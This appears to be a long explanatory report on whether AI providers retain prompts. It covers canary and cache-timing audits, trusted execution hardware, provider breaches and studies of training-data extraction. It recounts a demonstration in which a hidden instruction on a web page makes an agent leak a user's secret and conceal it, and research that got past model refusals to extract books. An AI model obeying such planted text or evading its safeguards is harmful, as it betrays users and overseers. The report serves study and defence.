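Several providers published their own accounts, of which Together AI's best shows how a copy comes to exist. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts to three models while testing software, mainly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private online repository. An AI agent working on one of the company's public programming projects then published a credential that opened the private repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples,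 which included five of Dragos's planted credentials.

Together AI says it was authorized to collect the samples for testing. But no customer reading about a 30-day log would have thought of an engineer's test data, and nobody outside the company would have known the data existed if the credential had stayed secret.

Phala, which runs models only inside trusted execution environments, and Novita, which hosts MiniMax models, also published incident reports. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, gave the most cautious advice. It told customers to assume that any secret they had sent to three of those models through its platform had been exposed, and to replace any keys and passwords they found in their prompts and outputs.

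Customers can reduce their exposure somewhat. OpenRouter's developer interface has a setting that sends requests only to ZDR endpoints, and another that can exclude providers which may store data but allows them by default. Turning off training in the account settings still allows providers that keep prompts without training on them. Dragos also recommends that customers choose the underlying providers directly, avoid resale marketplaces, and plant their own canaries.

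### What an untouched canary shows

Suppose the lawyer's firm takes this advice, sends a provider 10,000 prompts with a different canary in each, and nobody touches any of them. Let p be the chance that a prompt leads to someone using its canary. As with the failed questions in the first section, the upper limit on p is the value that gives complete silence a 5 percent chance:

    (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05
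    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

So p is at most about 0.03 percent. At a provider that handled ten million prompts a day, that would still allow 3,000 of them to be misused.

The figure applies only to misuse that sets off a canary. If a thief tries one in ten of the keys in stolen prompts, the firm can conclude only that the thief steals less than about 0.3 percent of prompts. If the thief tries one in a hundred, the limit rises to about 3 percent. The canaries give no limit for a thief who reads every prompt but never tries a key, a provider that quietly writes every prompt to disk, or a competitor who wants the purchase price in the merger agreement rather than the passwords. Thieves who have read about Dragos's work also have a new reason to be careful with keys they find in prompts.

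The calculation also treats the 10,000 prompts as independent, but thefts are often bunched together. If an intruder copies all of a provider's traffic on three days out of 90, a firm that sends all its canaries on one randomly chosen day has a 97 percent chance of missing all three. If the firm instead sends about 111 a day throughout the period, the intruder will copy more than 300 of them. The test therefore has to run continuously, and the firm has to keep watching after it ends, since one of Dragos's links surfaced 24 days later.

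Canaries can also provide evidence that a company trained on a text, which requires a different test.

### Finding a cache with a stopwatch

Timing can reveal a stored key-value cache even if nobody has misused it, because the cache speeds up the reply to any later prompt with the same opening. To test a service for this, an auditor sends a long prompt from one account, sends another with the same opening from a second account, and measures how long the second reply takes to begin. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the results with the times for fresh random prompts of the same length.

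If the accounts don't share a cache, the two sets of times should come from the same probability distribution. Suppose an auditor collects 30 pairs of times and the matching prompt is faster in every pair. Without a shared cache, each member of a pair would be equally likely to be faster, so the chance of this result would be 2^(−30), about one in a billion. A test like this can detect a speedup much smaller than the ordinary variation in response times.

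In a student project at Stanford, Gu ran audits of this kind on commercial services and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. In the version published in 2025, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight, so most providers with a detectable cache shared it between users.

The audits also revealed a detail that OpenAI had not made public. Its embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for use in searches, is built like the models that generate text, in that its calculations for early tokens don't depend on later ones. Gu could work this out because the service answered faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one, which is possible only with that design.

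A fast reply from a shared cache only confirms an attacker's guess about how somebody's recent prompt began. The attacker can't read the lawyer's agreement out of the cache, so they need a good guess to start with. The attack matters most for standard documents, where an attacker may know the template and want to find out which company's name is in the first line. Even then, the test doesn't reveal who sent the matching prompt.

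Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes. Most providers now keep separate caches for each account or organization. A gateway that sends all its customers' requests through a single account can undermine this separation, because the provider may treat them as one customer and let them share a cache.

Providers have little reason to give up caching altogether. OpenAI has charged 90 percent less for cached input with its GPT-5 models, and Google has matched that discount. Separate caches stop a stranger from learning about the lawyer's prompts, but they also stop an outside auditor from detecting them. The lawyer can still resend the agreement an hour later and see whether the reply starts sooner. A fast reply would show that the cache has survived, but a slow one could mean that the provider has erased it, moved it to slower storage or sent the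 request to a different machine.

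## Can secure hardware show that a server forgets what it reads?

Canary and timing tests examine a service from outside, so they can't rule out a stored copy that nobody has used. Private inference provides evidence from inside the machine. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and customers can use attestation to check which software is running there. The operator can still copy all of the TEE's memory, but the copy is encrypted with a key that stays inside the chip.

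### From start-up to deletion

The processor sets up the TEE when the server starts. In current systems the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, and no other program can read its memory, not even the operating system that manages the server. Language models also need graphics processors or other accelerators, so the protection has to cover those too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode and receive the prompt encrypted. The designer attaches accelerators without such a mode to the main processor's TEE. Either way, the customer has to trust the companies that made the chips.

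The hardware then measures the software. Before each piece runs, the machine computes its fingerprint, a fixed-length number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the software changes, and folds it into a running total:

    new total = hash(old total, fingerprint of the next piece)

The final total depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. A provider that loads a logging program can't remove it from the total afterwards, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash.

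When the lawyer's software connects, it sends a random number and asks for an attestation. The chip signs the total together with that number, so the operator cannot reuse an attestation made when the server was running other software. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. As long as nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature therefore shows that a genuine chip started up with particular software.

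The lawyer's software compares the total with a list of accepted values, so whoever controls that list decides which values pass. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe how sol pbc, a small company that makes a journal program called solstone, handles this. The accepted values are part of the open-source program on the customer's computer, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version. The program sends nothing if any check fails.

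If the checks pass, the lawyer's software encrypts the agreement with a public key that the attestation authenticates. The TEE generated the matching private key, which never leaves it. Bednar (2026) notes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that restarting the machine destroys this key. Everything between the lawyer and the TEE, such as the provider's routing equipment, handles only encrypted text.

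Finally, the software answers the prompt and deletes it. The hardware signs nothing at this stage, so deletion depends on the program, and programs fail at it in ordinary ways. The company sol pbc designed its server software so that nothing customers send is written to storage. But the model server keeps a key-value cache of each journal's recent prompts until newer data replaces it or the machine restarts. A second cache, for pictures, doesn't separate one customer's journal from another's. The company disclosed both problems itself in November 2026 and plans to fix them in its next release.

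### What a valid attestation leaves open

Consider two servers:

    Server 1: read prompt; send answer; erase prompt
    Server 2: read prompt; send answer; send prompt to the operator

A server that erases the lawyer's agreement and one that keeps it can both run in a genuine TEE and produce a valid attestation. Their fingerprints differ, but each is only a string of digits, so the lawyer can't tell from them which server erases the agreement.

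To conclude that a service keeps nothing, the lawyer has to know that the hardware works as its maker claims, that the machine is running a particular program, and that this program never stores a prompt or sends it anywhere it shouldn't go. If the hardware works, attestation identifies the program but doesn't show how it behaves. Somebody has to establish that separately, by reading the code, testing it or proving properties of it.

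Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, make the same point about protected virtual machines, which can use the network and disk like any other machine unless their software prevents it. The TEE doesn't protect data written to disk, so the software has to encrypt it first.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the customer's ability to audit where their data goes as beneficial but optional. Without it, they write, the customer has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. They require the equivalent audit for the model's weights, so their design gives the AI company a firmer assurance about its weights than it gives the lawyer about the merger agreement.

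An audit also goes out of date with each new release. The release has a new fingerprint, so someone has to examine the changes before the customer can rely on it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the most fully documented system of this kind. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The company's document *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system.

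Apple's first requirement is transient processing, which it calls stateless computation. A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. The software deletes the data when the response is complete. The server also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled requests. At every restart, it generates a new random encryption key for its data disk, which makes anything left there unreadable. These precautions limit how long data can survive by accident, but they don't rule out its survival.

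Apple also wants "enforceable guarantees", which don't depend on employees following rules. Only code that Apple has signed for a particular server can run there, and nobody can add code while the server is running. To meet the requirement of no privileged runtime access, Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use. Only predefined and audited records can leave the server. This should prevent the kind of leak that Together AI's saved test samples caused.

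Non-targetability means that someone who breaks into one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The user's device encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. If there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for 10 chosen at random, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 percent of all requests but couldn't choose whose.

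The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is meant to let outsiders check what the program does. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a public log, where it can't remove entries undetected, and its devices send data only to servers whose software fingerprint is in the log. It also publishes the software for researchers to take apart, provides tools for running it on a Mac, and pays for important findings.

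Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a server may be processing requests with code that no outsider has read. Apple publishes some of the security-critical source code, but most of what researchers get is compiled software, which is harder to study. Until the software is published, the log works mainly as a deterrent. If Apple ran a release that copied prompts, it would have permanently recorded that release's fingerprint and promised to give researchers the evidence.

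Apple designs and certifies the chips in its own servers and writes the software, so a customer trusts one company for nearly everything. But an independent observer monitors the inspection of new servers. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's claims about its controls over the provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026, in a report that Apple (2026) published.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors, with Google's Titan security chip. The five requirements stay the same, but the new version relies less on any one manufacturer. For components that an attacker could use to smuggle out data, attestation must depend on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the system.

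Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, say the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Apple was a little more cautious in its own announcement, saying the system would reach its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere

OpenAI is now testing something similar for businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of customers had begun using Private Inference. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, and that the company is adding capacity but has given no date for general release.

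凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes this and Anthropic's plan to leave safety records in customers' own cloud accounts as a move from promising not to look at data to building systems that make looking impossible. That is a fair description of the aim, but if nobody outside the company can read the software, customers still have to trust the company's word about what it does.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has acknowledged this problem. In September 2026 it added a TEE option to Model Vault, which gives a business its own deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026) writes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that every response comes with an attestation report, and that Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Until then, customers can check that Cohere's approved software is running but have to trust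 the company about what that software does. Kerner also found it unclear whether the hardware is checked with every request or only when the machine starts.

| System | Stage in late 2026 | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own servers | In use | Public log, compiled software, part of the source code |
| Apple, on Google's servers | Introduced in June 2026 | Compiled software and live research servers, both promised in June |
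| Cohere Model Vault | On sale | Attestation reports; serving software promised |
| OpenAI Private Inference | In testing | Attestations, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Published design principles | The design paper |
| solstone | On sale | Customer's program, recipe for the server software |

Being able to inspect how server software is built is useful only if someone does so, and sol pbc says that nobody outside the company has yet independently rebuilt its server software or audited the design.

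### A safety check with a memory

Private Inference would make it harder for OpenAI to notice that a customer is using its models to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI intends Private Safety Processing, an automated search for misuse across related requests, to solve that problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of someone who disguises an attack as routine research. When the system finds something, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues more generally that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks.

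An alert of this kind can't carry much information. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, it could take 80 forms, so it would carry at most log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits, or roughly the answers to six yes-or-no questions. Nobody could reconstruct the merger agreement from that. But an alert can still reveal something the lawyer wanted to keep private, and repeated alerts would reveal more. The limit also assumes that the software sends OpenAI nothing else, so it still matters who has checked the software.

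The system also has to retain some information. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that detecting behavior over time requires remembering something over time. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. For instance, if OpenAI suspends an account over an alert, the customer must use its own records to work out what happened, and OpenAI can't see the text unless the customer shares it.

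### Three failures in November 2026

Smaller companies adopted TEEs for AI before OpenAI did and made privacy their main selling point. Three of them had serious problems in November 2026, none of which required breaking the chip's protection.

Phala, apparently one of the providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study, used TEEs to show customers that it kept its zero-retention promise. But the server that attackers reached was running in a developer bypass mode. According to Miller, a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack, which also relied on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard. Steve Phillips, a developer, had already reported cases in which customers' requests passed through software left in a similar mode.

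Losing OpenRouter's business was expensive for Phala, which had been receiving between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day from it until November 11 and received none after that. Miller notes that providers relying on TEEs handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three providers it removed. But three cases are very weak evidence about whether such providers are less safe than others.

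At NEAR AI, the TEE was switched on, but the software inside it was vulnerable. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can execute incoming data as code, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password. NEAR AI had never set one, so the function's only protection from the internet was the company's own proxy, which passed requests to the model. The proxy had a bug that let an outside request reach the function. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used the two flaws together to run malicious code.

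NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and chat histories from some of 18 older agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

A customer who checked NEAR AI's attestation that weekend would probably have found nothing wrong. The measurement covers the software a machine starts with, and code that an attacker injects later doesn't ordinarily change that measurement. The attestation would have correctly identified the program without showing that an attacker could break into it.

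Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing this. They had been examining each of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August they noted that the control functions needed no password, and in September they noted that only the proxy protected them. But they missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run code.

The third problem was in the encryption that Venice, a reseller, provides between its customers and a TEE run by Phala. The customer's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE and supplies a second public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. This second key travels in an unprotected part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could replace this key with their own and read the answer. The security researcher who reported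 the flaw, known as KTibow, said an insider could also expose the prompt by inserting an instruction to repeat the whole conversation.

Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the flaw while looking at the same code. Miller wrote one of them, and Bednar wrote two.

Bednar had found several other limits in Venice's system in August. The gateway's settings allowed public logs and error messages that could contain fragments of failed requests. The attestation didn't show whether someone had placed a key inside the TEE that gave full remote control of it. The measurement didn't cover the model's weights or the software that runs the model. Bednar still thinks the evidence is substantially better than an ordinary provider's promise, which seems right, but a customer reading "end-to-end encrypted" would not have guessed at these exceptions.

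The reviewers were mostly volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, a framework that Phala and NEAR AI both use. None of the providers Miller knows of offers a reward for finding flaws in the software.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that cast doubt on the security of the hardware itself. In each, the attacker opens a server and fits a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM board cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the others cost less than $1,000.

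The processors' memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Someone recording the traffic could spot repetitions and use them to work out secrets. WireTap and TEE.fail used this weakness to recover the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Anyone holding such a key can sign an attestation for software running outside a TEE, and the customer's checks will pass. Battering RAM instead redirected memory addresses so that protected data ended up where the attacker could access it.

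WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer servers with Intel's and AMD's latest protections. TEE.fail also showed that stolen keys could undermine the protected mode of NVIDIA's graphics processors.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were never designed to withstand someone who can tamper with the memory connections. That is accurate, but it is a problem for private inference because the TEE is supposed to keep out the operator, and the operator or the cloud company it rents from has physical access to the machines. Software updates can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

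Providers can still make such an attack less useful. If a customer's software accepts attestations only from machines on a known list, a key taken from another server won't work. Apple's list of Google hardware serves this purpose. Apple also requires keys from two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough for the most sensitive components. sol pbc, by contrast, says its evidence does not show whether a machine belongs to the company or where it is.

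A chip maker could also secretly help a provider by signing false attestations. Bednar considers this very unlikely, because the providers are tiny compared with Intel and discovery would ruin Intel's reputation. This argument is persuasive for Venice or Phala but weaker for a government that can order a chip maker to cooperate. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists other parties that users must trust, including outside network operators and the systems that monitor abuse.

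### Recording what leaves

Even if the hardware works and the code is sound, a service that acts on the lawyer's behalf has to let some information out. An agent that searches the web for the company named in the merger agreement sends that name to a search engine. Shiina and colleagues, who work at the company Acompany, propose a system called CORDE that keeps the user's data inside the TEE by default. Before any data leaves, CORDE must record in a ledger that the user can inspect exactly what is being sent, to whom and why.

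The CORDE demonstration shows why this would be useful. A user tells an agent a secret, asks it not to share the secret, and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without telling the user. The agent obeys, and its reply mentions only the opening hours. CORDE doesn't prevent the leak, but the user can find the secret in an outgoing request recorded in the ledger.

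The ledger runs in its own TEE. When the agent tries to send something out, the software around it submits the record to the ledger and sends the data only after the ledger confirms that the record is permanently stored. The programmers' tools help enforce this order by labelling every value derived from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, and rejecting code that could send a labelled value without a record.

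A dishonest provider might run two genuine ledgers, record disclosures in one and show the lawyer the other. Both would pass attestation, so CORDE has each ledger create a unique signing key when it starts. The lawyer's software notes that key before sending anything and later accepts only records signed with it. When the service saves an encrypted conversation, the ledger holds the decryption key and releases it only to verified software connected to the same ledger, so the provider can't reopen the conversation somewhere that keeps no records.

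All this added only 0.44 percent to the time agents took on AppWorld, a set of test tasks with frequent calls to outside services. But the system depends on the TEE hardware being secure and on somebody having audited both programs. It also depends on the provider avoiding tricks that would leave a trace, such as hiding the purchase price in an innocent-looking message. The ledger would contain that message, but the lawyer might not recognize what it meant. The system doesn't cover leaks through timing or what a recipient does with the data afterwards.

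CORDE also does not count encrypted storage as disclosure if only the protected service can decrypt it, so a service could keep the merger agreement for years without adding an entry to the ledger. When part of the agreement does leave the TEE, the ledger stores an exact copy of that part so that the lawyer can read it later.

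## How much training data stays in a model's weights?

Deleting a document, or sealing it inside secure hardware, does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on it. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted in Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*), and Google made a similar statement to regulators. Researchers have since recovered entire books from some models, but only a few famous titles.

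### Memorization and how to measure it

Memorization is the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, and it is easy to confuse with general knowledge. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the value of 2¹⁰⁰. If the model later prints that number, it may have remembered the answer or worked it out. Thousands of public contracts contain nearly the same governing-law clause as the merger agreement, so a model that had never seen the agreement could probably write the clause almost word for word, but it couldn't work out the purchase price from those contracts.

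Nobody can read memorized text directly from a model's weights, so researchers usually measure extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. A model must have memorized training data to reproduce it, but it may also have memorized data that nobody can extract.

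In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and a match that long is usually hard to explain as coincidence.

In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage either passes or fails. But most services choose tokens partly at random, so a probabilistic version of the test asks how likely the right continuation is. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ the probability of the correct second token once the first is in place, and so on:

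    q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀
    chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even this small q is a strong sign of memorization, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average. If the text were about as hard for the model to predict as ordinary prose, at roughly three bits per token, q would be 2^(−150), or less than one in 10⁴⁴. Anyone who has the weights can calculate q without generating any samples.

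Requiring an exact match also misses near-copies, such as a passage reproduced with one comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta. The model's most likely continuation was slightly wrong, so the simple test would find no match. But the model had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact text, and a 36 percent chance of producing either the exact text or one of two close variants.

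There are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, so adding up the probabilities of all the variants is impractical. Cooper and colleagues search for the most likely variants and add up their probabilities, which takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The result can be too low but never too high. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on text from Wikipedia and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. They found that 1.42 percent of passages were extractable with exact matching and 2.57 percent with near-exact matching. For some passages, including near-exact matches raised the probability from zero to more than 0.85.

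### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorize in total by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by memorizing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so held 11 bits of information, or 704 bits per 64-token sequence. A trained model that predicts a sequence well can be used to compress it, and the number of bits saved measures how much of the sequence the model has memorized.

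As the datasets grew, the total amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off. That level was proportional to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

These models had at most 20 million parameters. The figure also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test. Both results come from particular training runs, so a model trained with a better method might store more.

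If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 TB of text. It could memorize only about one part in 2,000 of that text. If its capacity were spread evenly across the tokens, it would come to about 0.002 bits per token, or 58 bits (about seven characters) for the whole 30,000-token merger agreement.

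This average is a poor guide to any one document, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly. If text compresses to three bits per token, 3.6 GB could hold about 320,000 complete agreements of that length. Even 58 bits would be more than enough to store the price, which is the fact the lawyer most wants to protect, since a price given to three significant figures takes only about 10 bits.

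### Repetition, size and rarity

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model generated a passage with ten copies in its training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as a passage with one copy. Liu and colleagues tended to recover more of a book's text when the book had more ratings on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Popular books are quoted and copied more widely online, so their text probably appears more often in training data.

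Larger models also memorize more. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that the share of extractable text rises steadily with the logarithms of the model's size and the number of copies of the text in the training data. Morris and colleagues saw the same effect of size in their small models, and found that a model memorizes less about each item as its training set grows.

The effect of rarity is harder to predict. Rare text usually has few copies, which makes memorization less likely. But a model can't guess an unusual name or number from general knowledge, so it can only learn to predict it by memorizing it. Memorization may therefore be easier to detect for a secret than for a cliché.

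If a user's prompt enters a training set at all, it will often be there only once. In the closest experiment to this case, Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of web text and trained models on samples of different sizes. Models trained on very small samples could complete every training passage, but those trained on large samples completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so general knowledge of language could explain all their successes.

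This is fairly good news for someone whose document appears once among trillions of tokens. But the result is an average over short passages in small models, so a model could still have memorized a few unusual passages. The lawyer may also have supplied more copies than it seems. Twenty drafts of the agreement repeat most of its clauses twenty times, and software that removes exact duplicates may miss them because each draft is slightly different.

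### Books from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well these safeguards work on four models that were on sale in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

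The count includes only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The table shows each model's best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
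| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four. None could continue it. They also couldn't continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, although it was in a widely used collection of pirated books.

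These results show that a commercial model's weights can contain a long work almost word for word, but not that this is likely for a private document, because the researchers mostly chose famous books that another model had memorized, according to an earlier study.

### A dispute over fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues studied the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of other books and compared the models' passages with the originals, using 81 books by 47 authors.

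Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the models reproduced text by many unrelated authors, and the longest exact passages were more than 460 words long. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had a much weaker effect. This suggests that training on real books makes it easier to extract text the models had already memorized.

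The most widely quoted result, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, is less secure. Cooper, who also worked on the extraction study by Ahmed and colleagues, published a detailed criticism in September 2026 after people considering lawsuits asked about the paper. The percentage counts every word of a book that falls within a run of at least five words matching the models' output in any of 100 attempts at each excerpt. For a typical book, this compares about 100 books' worth of generated text with one original, and five words in a row can easily match by chance.

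The summaries can also make a model appear to have memorized text when it hasn't. They contain names, events and short phrases from the original, in the original order, so a capable model can sometimes rebuild a sentence from the summary alone. Cooper wanted the researchers to run the same test on books published after the models' training, because any memorization it found in those books would have to be a false positive. Cooper also estimated that generating the GPT-4o results alone cost about $11,500, which is expensive for scattered fragments of books that are available to buy.

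A revised version of the paper supports part of this criticism. For models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, about 77 percent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6 percent of the matches, or roughly 3 percent of an average book. But the results vary greatly between books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain.

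The revision also includes a check for chance matches. Text the models generated from summaries of one book matched an unrelated book by about 11 percent on average, compared with 49 percent in the real tests on other authors. This helps, but it can't measure how much a book's own summary reveals about its text, because the check used summaries of a different book.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorized text. Even without the disputed percentage, there is strong evidence that training text stays in the weights. Before Meta trained it to act as an assistant, Llama 3.1 405B could produce up to 2,680 consecutive words from a book. Assistant training suppressed most of this recall, but fine-tuning brought much of it back, so the text must still have been in the weights.

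### Conversations and redacted names

Books poorly represent what customers send to a chatbot. A provider that trains on customers' conversations may well use them in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (*Extracting alignment data in open models*, 2025) looked for data from this stage in OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training examples.

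Barbero and colleagues had the model generate a million texts from only the marker that opens a user's turn, then searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match to each one. They found almost no copies when they compared spelling, but far more when they used an embedding model to compare meaning. In one case, the model reproduced a maths problem and its worked solution but changed the incorrect answer choices. The two versions scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.70 for similarity of spelling, below the usual cutoff of 0.9. They estimate that matching by spelling misses at least nine-tenths of the data their method can recover.

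A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than a long word-for-word match, because a model trained on thousands of maths problems can write a new one in the same style. But for a confidential document, a paraphrase can be as damaging as a quotation. The method also requires control over the hidden markers around a user's message, which commercial services normally don't allow.

Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with blanks and fill them in any order. They can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it, so they can be given a response and made to fill in the prompt. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, going through the data five times. When given only a response, LLaDA reproduced the exact prompt 3.4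 percent of the time and Dream 1.8 percent. These prompts came from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can work out a new user's prompt from the response.

The researchers ran another test with emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. After fine-tuning on 10,000 messages, LLaDA could fill in 40.5 percent of the email addresses they blanked out, up from 1.4 percent. For phone numbers, the figure rose from 0.3 to 28.9 percent. Later training on unrelated conversations made the email addresses harder to recover but had little effect on the phone numbers.

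This test resembles a real risk for the lawyer. Companies sometimes publish agreements with the sensitive terms blacked out. If a provider had fine-tuned a model of this kind on the full version, a rival could give the model the public version and ask it to fill in the gaps. The risk is greatest when the training set is small and repeated several times, as in this experiment.

### Why failing to extract a document proves little

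A successful extraction shows that a model has memorized at least the text it produced, provided the passage is long enough and the prompt didn't give it away. The model may also have memorized text that an extraction attempt fails to produce. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues' first method stopped working when GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, but they found that starting from later chapters could extract other memorized passages.

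A tester can also fail repeatedly to draw out memorised text through bad luck, as with the questions about the lawyer's canary. Or the tester may search for the wrong wording, as in the exact-match search for the maths problem, or never think of the prompt that would have worked.

Weights can also hold information about a text without being able to reproduce it. In some of their models, Morris and colleagues could not extract any passages, yet a statistical test of whether a passage had been in the training data scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every extraction result is therefore a lower bound on what a model has memorized. The only upper bound here, total capacity, is far too loose to show that a model has kept nothing about a particular document.

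### Whether the law treats weights as storage

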